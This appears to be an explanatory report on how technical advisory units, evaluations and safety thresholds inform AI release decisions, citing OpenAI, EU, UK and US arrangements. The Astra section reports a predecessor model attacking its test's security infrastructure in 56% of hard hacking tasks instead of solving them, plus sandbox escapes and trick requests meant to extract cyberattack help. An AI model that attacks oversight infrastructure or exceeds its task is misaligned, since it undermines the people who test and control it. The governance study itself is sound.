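# Designing Technical Advisory Units for AI Safety Thresholds and Evaluations

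## What technical advisory units do and what safety thresholds are

A technical advisory unit, or technical unit, is a body that tests AI models, studies the harm they could cause and advises whoever has to act on the findings. It does not make the final decision. Much of its advice concerns safety thresholds. A threshold is a stated level that triggers a duty or restriction once a model reaches it, such as having to notify a regulator, add safeguards or hold back a release.

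OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the late summer of 2026 with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet reported) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

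The model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The testers suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

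No test score can settle whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems, so OpenAI had to make a judgment. It decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it released Astra two days after announcing the finding (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). According to AINews, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such evidence and can recommend release, stronger protection or delay, while the company's leadership makes the final decision. The technical unit is therefore separate from the decision-maker, but both are part of the company that wants to sell the model.

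### Evaluations and the three kinds of threshold

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. OpenAI tested Astra in all three ways. The exploit tests measured ability. To measure tendency, the testers set very hard hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. To measure safeguards, the testers sent Astra requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. It refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model relies on the tendency and safeguard results because the ability results were unfavorable.

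Thresholds also come in three kinds, and evaluations do a different amount of work in each.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. The best-known one is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to *Recital 112*. The provider's other duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

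Nobody needs an evaluation to tell whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. Developers plan their computation well in advance, so the answer is available before there is a finished model to test. Evaluations come in afterwards:

- A provider above the line can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).
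- The Commission can place a model below the line in the same class because of its capabilities or impact. It can do so unprompted or after a qualified alert, the formal warning that the EU's Scientific Panel of outside experts can issue.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better optimisation and new model designs can raise capability with no extra computation. Where to set the threshold is also debatable. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier in 2024, while the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order, since revoked, covered only models beyond it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer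 look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's Critical level is an example, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had yet to use such thresholds. That changed in June 2026 with the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs US security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

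Evaluations are the main evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and they have to find the most that the model can do. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) describes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The scoring method also matters. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agent testing, gives the example of a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight and so misses a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

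A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone is prepared to tolerate. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collected these examples, found no AI company with a clear limit of this kind. They sketch a possible one, under which a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

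An evaluation supplies only part of a risk estimate. In an invented example, ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A trial then shows that access to a model doubles each group's chance, which raises the expected number to 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. The trial measured only the doubling, so estimates of the number of groups, their starting chance and the harm that one success would do have to come from elsewhere, and for AI these estimates are poor.

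That is why Koessler and colleagues recommend an indirect approach. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm, roughly estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and uses that level as the everyday trigger. Koessler and colleagues would let the risk threshold inform the choice of trigger but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve.

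### Five jobs behind one decision

People often speak of "AI safety testing" as if it were a single activity. A threshold decision involves at least five:

- Studying the risk: working out how a model could lead to harm, how likely the harm is and how severe. The technical name is risk assessment.
- Testing the model: running evaluations on one particular system. A team can do this very well and still know little about how many people would misuse the result.
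- Proposing the threshold: turning what is known into a line that somebody could adopt, with exact wording or a number, and with the duties that follow.
- Deciding: adopting the line and, later, finding that a given model has crossed it. These are two decisions, possibly years apart. Both belong to risk management, which means choosing what to do about a risk and how much of it to accept. Whoever takes them is the deciding council here, even where it is one minister, one agency head or a company's leadership.
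- Enforcing: making sure that the developer does what the decision requires, with some penalty if it does not.

OpenAI did all five for Astra. Governments divide them among more organisations and leave some undone. In the table below, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. CAISSI is the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a testing unit in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until recently. The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency. The US column covers only the cyber threshold of Executive Order 14409, because US developers mostly set their own thresholds for other dangers.

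| Job | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the risk | Developers and the Scientific Panel | AISI | CAISSI |
| Testing the model | Developers, by legal duty | AISI, by voluntary agreement | CAISSI and security agencies, by voluntary agreement |
| Proposing the threshold | European Commission | Developers, for their own models | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Deciding | European Commission | Developers | Director of the NSA |
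| Enforcing | European Commission | No dedicated AI regulator | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary |

The UK column has less in it after the second row. Britain has no dedicated AI law and relies on voluntary agreements and existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. The institute described AISI's work as disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

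In the US the gap is at the bottom of the column, because the order expressly rules out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing. The government can still act by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the tests had little influence on the outcome. Testing took place, but no rule connected it to the decision to impose controls.

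### Three forms of technical unit

An expert panel consists of outside specialists who serve part-time for fixed terms and advise collectively. The EU's Scientific Panel is the main AI example.

A standing unit is a permanent office whose full-time technical staff run tests and studies themselves. AISI and CAISSI are both standing units.

A statutory advisory committee is created by a law that also specifies when the decision-making council must consult it. The established examples come from older fields such as nuclear power and air quality.

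The forms overlap a little, because the EU's panel also exists because of a law. The distinguishing feature of a statutory committee is therefore that the decision-maker is legally required to consult it.

Whatever form the unit takes, its founders have to put its mandate, work plan and accountability rules in writing. The mandate sets out what the unit may study, whom it advises and what access it can ask for. It can rest on a minister's decision or on a statute. In the US, CAISI now rests on the first kind of basis, and a bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would give it a statutory one, as FedScoop reports in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The work plan lists what the unit will test and study over a given period, and in what order. The accountability rules make both the unit and the deciding council answer for what they did. One such rule, a duty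 to give reasons, requires the council to explain publicly why it departed from advice.

### Separation and grounding

There is a decent argument that thresholds are better grounded when one body studies the evidence and another makes the decisions. Koessler and colleagues identify three choices behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. Skill at testing models gives nobody special authority over these choices, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make them. Separation may also protect the evidence, since a person who will have to defend a decision has a motive to read the test results in its favour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about Executive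 Order 14409. The Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

The opposite worry is that a separate unit becomes isolated from the rest of government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and that a White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could lead staff to alter or mute their findings. Others expected the move to bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, and both groups could be right.

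Settling the matter takes a measure of "better grounded" that does not depend on liking the result. Grounding, as used here, is how far a reader can trace a threshold to evidence about harm, to stated uncertainty and to an openly made value choice. For any threshold, three questions can be put to the published record, each with the answer yes, partly or no:

1. Is there evidence that links this level, rather than one well above or below it, to a particular harm?
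2. Did the people who set it say how unsure they were, and what would follow if they had erred in either direction?
3. Did someone with the authority to do so state how much risk they were accepting, and why?

OpenAI's Critical level scores "partly" on the first question because its wording describes abilities that plainly bear on serious cyberattacks. It does worse on the third question. *Path to Astra* concludes that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but does not say how much risk would count as sufficiently small. The NSA's threshold may rest on excellent evidence, but outsiders cannot score it. The benchmark behind it is classified, and the White House did not publish the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

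A threshold can score high and still be wrong. People can carefully document their evidence and doubts but set the threshold too high or too low, and an arbitrary number can turn out to be about right. But when a well-grounded threshold is wrong, a later reader can find the faulty step and correct it.

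## Dividing a threshold decision between experts and deciders

Every safety threshold mixes questions of fact with choices. How often people attempt a certain attack is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer well. How many extra attacks would be too many is a choice that no study can settle, because it depends on what people value and what they would give up for more safety. Whoever sets up a technical unit should therefore start by separating the threshold's factual questions, which the unit can work on, from the choices, which the deciding council has to answer for.

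### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government worries about one kind of attack, which does about the same harm each time it succeeds. It wants to know how much a model may help attackers before extra safeguards become compulsory. The added yearly risk is:

added risk = N × p0 × (u − 1)

N is the number of serious attempts a year, p0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and u is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. If u is 1, the model makes no difference, and if u is 2, it doubles the chance of success. The government expects N × p0 successful attacks a year without the model and N × p0 × u with it. The formula gives the difference.

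Suppose the council will tolerate an added risk of 0.001, or one extra successful attack every thousand years. The highest u it can accept is then 1 + 0.001 / (N × p0). If N × p0 is 0.005, the limit is 1.2, so a model may raise the attackers' chances by at most a fifth.

Estimates of N × p0 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, though, and the limit moves a long way when they are:

| N × p0 | Successful attacks without the model | Highest u the council can accept |
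|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | One every 2,000 years | 3 |
| 0.005 | One every 200 years | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | One every 20 years | 1.02 |

The council's tolerance and the model are the same in every row. Only the estimate of the background danger changes, and depending on that estimate, the model is allowed to triple the attackers' chances or barely raise them.

The four numbers come from different people:

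- N comes from intelligence services and the police. They count only the attempts they detect, and for rare attacks a few quiet years prove little.
- p0 comes from specialists in the weapon or the type of attack. They have a handful of past cases to go on and fill the gaps with judgment.
- u comes from the technical unit, which can run an uplift trial: some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and the unit compares their success rates. The volunteers are rarely much like real attackers, and the task is usually only one step of an attack.
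- The tolerance of 0.001 comes from the council. People can disagree about it, but it isn't an estimate, so more research won't narrow it down.

Only u comes from testing the model, and it's probably the best known of the three estimates. A government that spends its whole budget on evaluations may therefore be improving the estimate that least needs improvement. In the bottom row of the table, better testing hardly helps. If a fifth of the volunteers succeed without the model, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to reliably detect a 2% relative rise.

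The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model could tempt more people to try. If it raised attempts by 10%, the limit of 1.2 would fall to about 1.09. The tolerance of 0.001 is also unclear until the council says whether it applies to each model or to all models on the market together, which is another choice about acceptable risk.

One question doesn't clearly belong to either the experts or the deciders. Suppose the unit reports that N × p0 is probably about 0.005 but could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.05. Someone has to decide whether to use the middle of the range or the cautious end. The evidence can't settle this because it only gives the range. But it isn't quite a choice about how much harm to accept either, since the council has already made that choice. Chemical regulators faced the same problem more than forty years ago.

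### The Red Book

In the 1970s US agencies began regulating many chemicals that might cause cancer, and fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Some critics suspected that officials let policy distort their reading of the science. The US Environmental Protection Agency's history of risk assessment mentions an early document on pesticides and cancer that had already recommended analysing health data independently of economic impact. Congress then asked for a study of whether to separate the scientific work from regulation altogether.

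The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book. Its committee of 14 drew a line between risk assessment and risk management, and broke assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the amount?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of it do people meet?
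4. Risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain?

The evidence has gaps at each step. For example, laboratories give animals high doses, while people are mostly exposed to low ones. An assessor has to pick a mathematical model to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and the choice depends partly on science and partly on how cautious the assessor thinks they should be. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices in risk management. Choosing between the middle and the cautious end of the range for N × p0 is a choice of this kind.

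The committee recommended that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it judged that moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies and into separate organisations was "not appropriate". Its main reason was that if assessment already involves policy choices, a separate body would be making those choices too, and would itself have to be politically accountable.

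The committee also had practical reasons, which came from comparing agencies with different arrangements. At the workplace safety regulator, one directorate both assessed risks and drew up the early options for dealing with them. The Food and Drug Administration's food bureau gave these tasks to separate offices within the bureau, and other regulators relied on assessments from outside bodies. No arrangement clearly produced better assessments than the others. Where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations, the committee saw the drawbacks it had expected, such as delay and assessments that didn't match the regulators' priorities. This is fairly weak evidence. The committee admitted that data were sparse, that there were no agreed criteria for judging the agencies, and that it had relied heavily on its own members' experience, so its failure to find a benefit from separation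 doesn't show that there isn't one.

In one case from the National Research Council's review, the Food and Drug Administration sent a scientific dispute over the sweetener aspartame to a board of three independent scientists. The parties argued at length over who should sit on the board and whether its members were objective, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the agency should not approve aspartame. The head of the agency rejected that conclusion, partly because he questioned the board's science, so the agency had to judge the science anyway.

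A bill in Congress, H.R. 638, would have prevented that kind of overruling. Fifteen full-time scientists outside the agencies would have settled disputed scientific questions within 90 days, and their findings would have bound the regulators. A chemical industry group wanted a part-time panel whose findings regulators would presume to be valid but could rebut. The committee rejected both ideas. It asked instead for written assessments that the public could read before the agency decided, review by outside scientists, and uniform guidelines for all federal agencies, as committee member D. Warner North later recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993).

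The committee intended the guidelines to handle the awkward middle category. An inference guideline fixes in advance which assumption assessors will use where the data don't settle the question. An AI council could adopt one too, for example by requiring the unit to use the upper end of its range for N × p0 whenever an attack could kill thousands of people. If the council does this before it considers any particular model, nobody can pick the assumption to suit the model. A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong for a particular case, so the committee wanted guidelines to leave room for unusual evidence.

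### Bringing the deciders in earlier

By the 2000s the EPA had different problems. Major assessments of some chemicals took more than ten years. The one for trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, began in the 1980s and wasn't due to finish until 2010. Decision-makers also often found that the available science didn't match what they needed to know.

The Red Book's successor, *Science and Decisions* (2009) from the National Academies, kept the four steps and the distinction between assessment and management. But it changed the question at the start. Assessors had been asking how likely and how bad a harm was. The new committee wanted them to ask what could be done about the harm and how the options compared. Its framework has three phases:

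1. Decision-makers, assessors and affected groups identify the problem, the available options and the studies needed to choose between them.
2. Assessors plan and carry out the assessment. They then check whether it is good enough to tell the options apart, and go back to planning if it isn't.
3. Decision-makers weigh the results together with costs and other concerns, and choose.

The National Academies describe a planning stage in which managers, in consultation with the assessors, define the goals, the options and how complex the assessment needs to be. The assessors then turn these into a workable plan. The EPA later put planning and scoping at the start of its framework for human health risks.

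A decision-maker who helps to frame the question may also try to steer the answer. The committee therefore insisted that managers' preferences must not improperly influence the assessment, and it wanted trial projects to check how well the protections worked. An instruction alone is a weak safeguard. Publishing a written, dated question before the work begins would be a stronger one, because outsiders could see whether anyone changed it after the results came in.

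The National Academies' committee also noticed that assessments often leave out chemicals nobody has studied properly, so the decision implicitly assumes they add no risk. The same thing happens with AI models when nobody has run a trial for some kind of attack. Without a figure for u, the council proceeds as if it were 1, which makes the added risk zero.

### The EU's legal split

The European Union made the organisational separation that the Red Book committee had advised against. The BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s had badly damaged trust in food regulators. In 2002 the EU adopted Regulation 178/2002, the General Food Law, which created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks and publishes scientific opinions, while the European Commission, the member states and the EU's legislators still decide what companies may sell.

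The regulation defines risk management as a process distinct from risk assessment, and its four assessment steps are close to those of the Red Book. Risk managers must take EFSA's opinions into account, but they may also weigh other legitimate factors. The recitals mention societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, as well as whether controls are feasible. The Commission can therefore accept all of EFSA's findings about a substance and still ban it for another reason.

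The separation between experts and deciders is only partial. The Commission, which makes the decisions, still frames much of the work because it sends EFSA many of its questions. The European Parliament and the member states can also ask for opinions, and EFSA can start work on its own initiative, which lets it warn about dangers nobody has asked about. The law also tries to protect the experts from outside influence through rules on conflicts of interest.

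The food and chemicals cases are an imperfect guide to AI because a model may be out of date within a year, while a chemical stays the same through ten years of study. Under the US cyber order, the government gets early access for at most 30 days, so a separate unit that needed a new request, plan and round of public comment for each model would report too late. Experts and deciders therefore have to do the joint scoping before the model arrives, and it has to cover a whole class of models.

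### Arguments for and against separation

The invented example shows what separating experts from deciders is supposed to prevent. Suppose a trial finds that a model multiplies attackers' chances by 1.5. With N × p0 at 0.005, the added risk is 0.0025, well over the council's threshold of 0.001. An agency that does every job itself and wants the model released can argue that N × p0 is really 0.0015, which lowers the added risk to 0.00075 and lets the model pass. The estimates are so poor that 0.0015 might even be defensible, and outsiders would see only the approval.

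If a separate unit has already published an estimate of 0.005, the council can still allow the release, but it must either dispute the estimate openly or admit that it tolerates more risk than it said. The unit's figure may be no more accurate than the agency's, but the separation lets people see that a change made for political reasons is a political choice.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objects that there is no existing line between the two jobs to find. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientists who advise US regulators. Their field, which she calls regulatory science, differs from ordinary research because it has deadlines, often works at the edge of what is known, and has to satisfy courts and officials as well as other scientists. In practice, experts and officials negotiate over which questions count as scientific, and that label gives the experts power.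 An AI unit that can call its choice of a cautious estimate "technical" has almost as much control over the limit on u in the example as the council does.

This objection is strong against the view that facts and values are already separate, but weaker against a council that decides where to divide them, records the decision and expects to revise it. Jasanoff's own cases partly support this approach, since she found that advice worked better where the boundary was negotiable than where people insisted on a rigid one. A unit's founders should probably expect to argue about the boundary every year or so.

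In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists face inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim, throughout a study and not only when they announce the conclusion. In one of her examples, different pathologists re-examined the same liver slides from a 1978 experiment on rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling the borderline slides cancerous risks overregulation, while calling them healthy risks missing a danger. Douglas argues that it's legitimate, and even necessary, to consider which mistake would be worse.

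The same thing can happen in an uplift trial. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and none of the others come close. With the model, 23 of 100 clearly succeed and another seven almost do. If the testers count only the clear successes, u is 1.15 and the model is within the limit of 1.2. If they also count the near misses, u is 1.5 and the model is over the limit. By choosing how to score near misses, the testers more or less make the council's decision.

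The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to this argument in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report how probable each claim is and leave the decision to others. A unit can do much of this by publishing both counts and what each would mean for the threshold. But it can't do this for every judgment, because a trial involves hundreds of small ones, and each probability depends on earlier judgments. For the judgments that could change the outcome, the Red Book's remedy is better. The unit writes the scoring rule before the trial, and the council approves it, knowing which mistakes the rule makes more likely.

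In her later work, Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence, so testers can't simply find what they would like to find. Her argument counts against the idea that a separate unit is free of values, but it is not a reason to return testing to whoever wants to release the model.

A separate unit can also do excellent work on the wrong question, which was the complaint behind *Science and Decisions*. In the example, a unit asked only "How dangerous is this model?" reports an added risk of 0.0025, and the council can only conclude that the risk is too high. Suppose the council had said at the start that it was also considering release to vetted customers only. The unit might then have found that vetting would keep the model out of 80% of attempts. The added risk would fall to 0.0005, which is within the tolerance, so the council would have an option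 it could accept without any change to the model.

Joint scoping solves most of this problem and barely reduces the unit's independence, provided that the council stays out of the work once it starts. Two of the National Research Council's concerns are harder to address. First, regulators who outsource all their assessments may lose the staff who can understand them, so a council needs a few technical people of its own even when it has a separate unit. Second, outside bodies are often late. A firm deadline helps, but the unit will sometimes have to report a wide range and admit that it ran out of time.

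There is a good case for a separate body when the decision-maker has a strong interest in the result, as a company does with its own model. The benefit is smaller when the decision-maker is a regulator with no commercial interest in the result, and written assessments, fixed guidelines and outside review may provide most of it.

### What experts think about setting thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what people in the field want. In the autumn of 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and the University of Oxford invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to say how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and roughly a quarter of those who gave their sector. The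 scores below are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On who should set thresholds, the answers were fairly clear:

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

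The experts also worried about motives. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest result in the survey after the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The statement that companies will play down risks to stay under a risk threshold scored 1.44.

These results lend some support to keeping companies from judging their own models alone, but they don't show that experts favour separating study from decision, because none of the survey's 13 questions covered that. A panel that "sets" a threshold could be choosing the tolerable risk, estimating the danger or doing both. If it does both, it combines the two tasks that the Red Book committee wanted to keep separate.

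Schuett and colleagues found that respondents most favored justifying capability thresholds with threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to harm. This option scored 1.05, compared with 0.61 for uplift trials and 0.54 for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, as the worked example does. Respondents from private companies gave the last option an average score of −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

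The experts did not agree on a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold. The average was 0.00, which the researchers attributed mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. This fits the example, where a tenfold error in N × p0 could lead to a harmless model being banned or a dangerous one being released. The experts did want risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22).

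The survey is a rough guide, and Schuett and colleagues call its results suggestive. Only 116 people finished it, and about 127 answered the question on who should set thresholds. It had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have led respondents to assume they are. The answers are also two years old, from before the US had its own capability threshold.

The council chooses the tolerable risk, but the experts gave little guidance on it. They wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42), but gave no method of choosing a tolerable risk more than mild support. Expert opinion scored 0.63, borrowing from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Looking at the risks people already accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored −0.02.

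## Part-time expert panels: the EU and UN models

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted mixed panels to set thresholds. Two large expert panels on AI have started work since then, but neither sets thresholds. The EU's Scientific Panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act and can formally warn them about a model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for every government and has no power over any model. Members of both panels serve part-time.

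### Who sits on the EU panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience in fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computation.

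The regulation also requires the panel to include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country, and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The minimum holds only if a suitable person applies and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had pushed for these quotas and could do so because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with frontier AI, and he wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose members on expertise alone.

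The European Commission still filled the quotas. Its published list includes at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries, and 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Iceland or Norway. The other 11 include researchers from Canada, the US, Britain and China, among them Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who also co-chairs the UN panel. The quotas left room for some prominent specialists, though outsiders can't tell whether better candidates missed out.

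The rules on company ties are fairly strict. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare their interests, including relevant ones of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Zenner had warned against being too strict about independence, because many of the best experts have had research grants or testing contracts from companies. He thought such ties were acceptable if enough other members had none.

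The panel is much less independent of the Commission, the deciding council that it advises:

- The Commission chooses the members. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair, after the panel has recommended them by majority vote. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës.
- The secretariat comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The panel can adopt its own rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement.
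- For each task the Commission, after consulting the chair, may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.

### What the EU panel can do

Much of the panel's work is ordinary advice. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, members can help to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and support national authorities that ask for help. They also have a part in three stronger measures:

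| Measure | Support needed on a full panel | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A simple majority, or 31 of 60 members | Act on the alert or close it |
| Request for a developer's information | One third, or 20 of 60 members | Send the request or refuse it |
| Evaluation of a model | None, since the Commission picks individual experts | Order the evaluation or not |

#### Qualified alerts

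The panel needs only a reasonable suspicion to issue an alert. Under Article 90, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, it may suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground lets the panel flag a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed.

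An alert goes through these steps:

1. Some members decide to prepare one. They don't need the Commission's permission.
2. They write down the relevant facts, their reasons and a contact point at the provider.
3. A majority of the panel approves the alert. The panel's rules may allow a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until the members have supplied it.
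5. The Office closes the alert or takes it further. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it can demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk.
6. If the Office does act, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers in response to an alert but does not have to, however large the majority behind it. Only the Commission can take binding steps, and it can also amend the compute threshold.

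The implementing regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although the Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information. The Office should have at least as strong a duty to explain why it closed an alert about a dangerous model. The regulation also requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for secrets, but it doesn't mention alerts, so the Office could probably close one without the public hearing about it.

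Pay is also a problem. Members receive a fee only when they work as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Those who draft an alert on their own initiative get only travel expenses. Some will do it anyway, but the arrangement rewards members least for the panel's most independent work.

#### Information requests

The panel can demand documents from a developer only through the Commission. A rapporteur, with the support of a third of the members, submits the request to the AI Office and has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It regularly reports its decisions to the AI Board.

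If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. Before that, the rapporteur must promise in writing to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how they will stay confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These rules protect companies' secrets, but they could make it harder to reach the majority needed for an alert. Suppose a rapporteur and two contributors find something alarming in a developer's files. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to trust their colleagues about documents they hadn't read. They might well do so, but a cautious expert might abstain. The evidence most likely to justify an alert is probably also the kind that companies keep secret.

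Hearings with outside groups give the panel one source of evidence that doesn't depend on developers' files. If three members ask for a hearing, the chair can have the secretariat organise it, and the Commission publishes the conclusions. Hearings suit general questions, such as how a type of attack works, better than questions about one company's unreleased model.

#### Evaluations

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do it. It can do so when a provider's answers leave too much unclear, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Before appointing a panel member, the Commission checks whether the evaluation would make it harder for that person to do a current panel task impartially. If it would, another member takes over the panel task.

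A member who tests a model in this way therefore works for the Commission. The panel as a whole can recommend a test but can't order one.

### The EU panel's first six months

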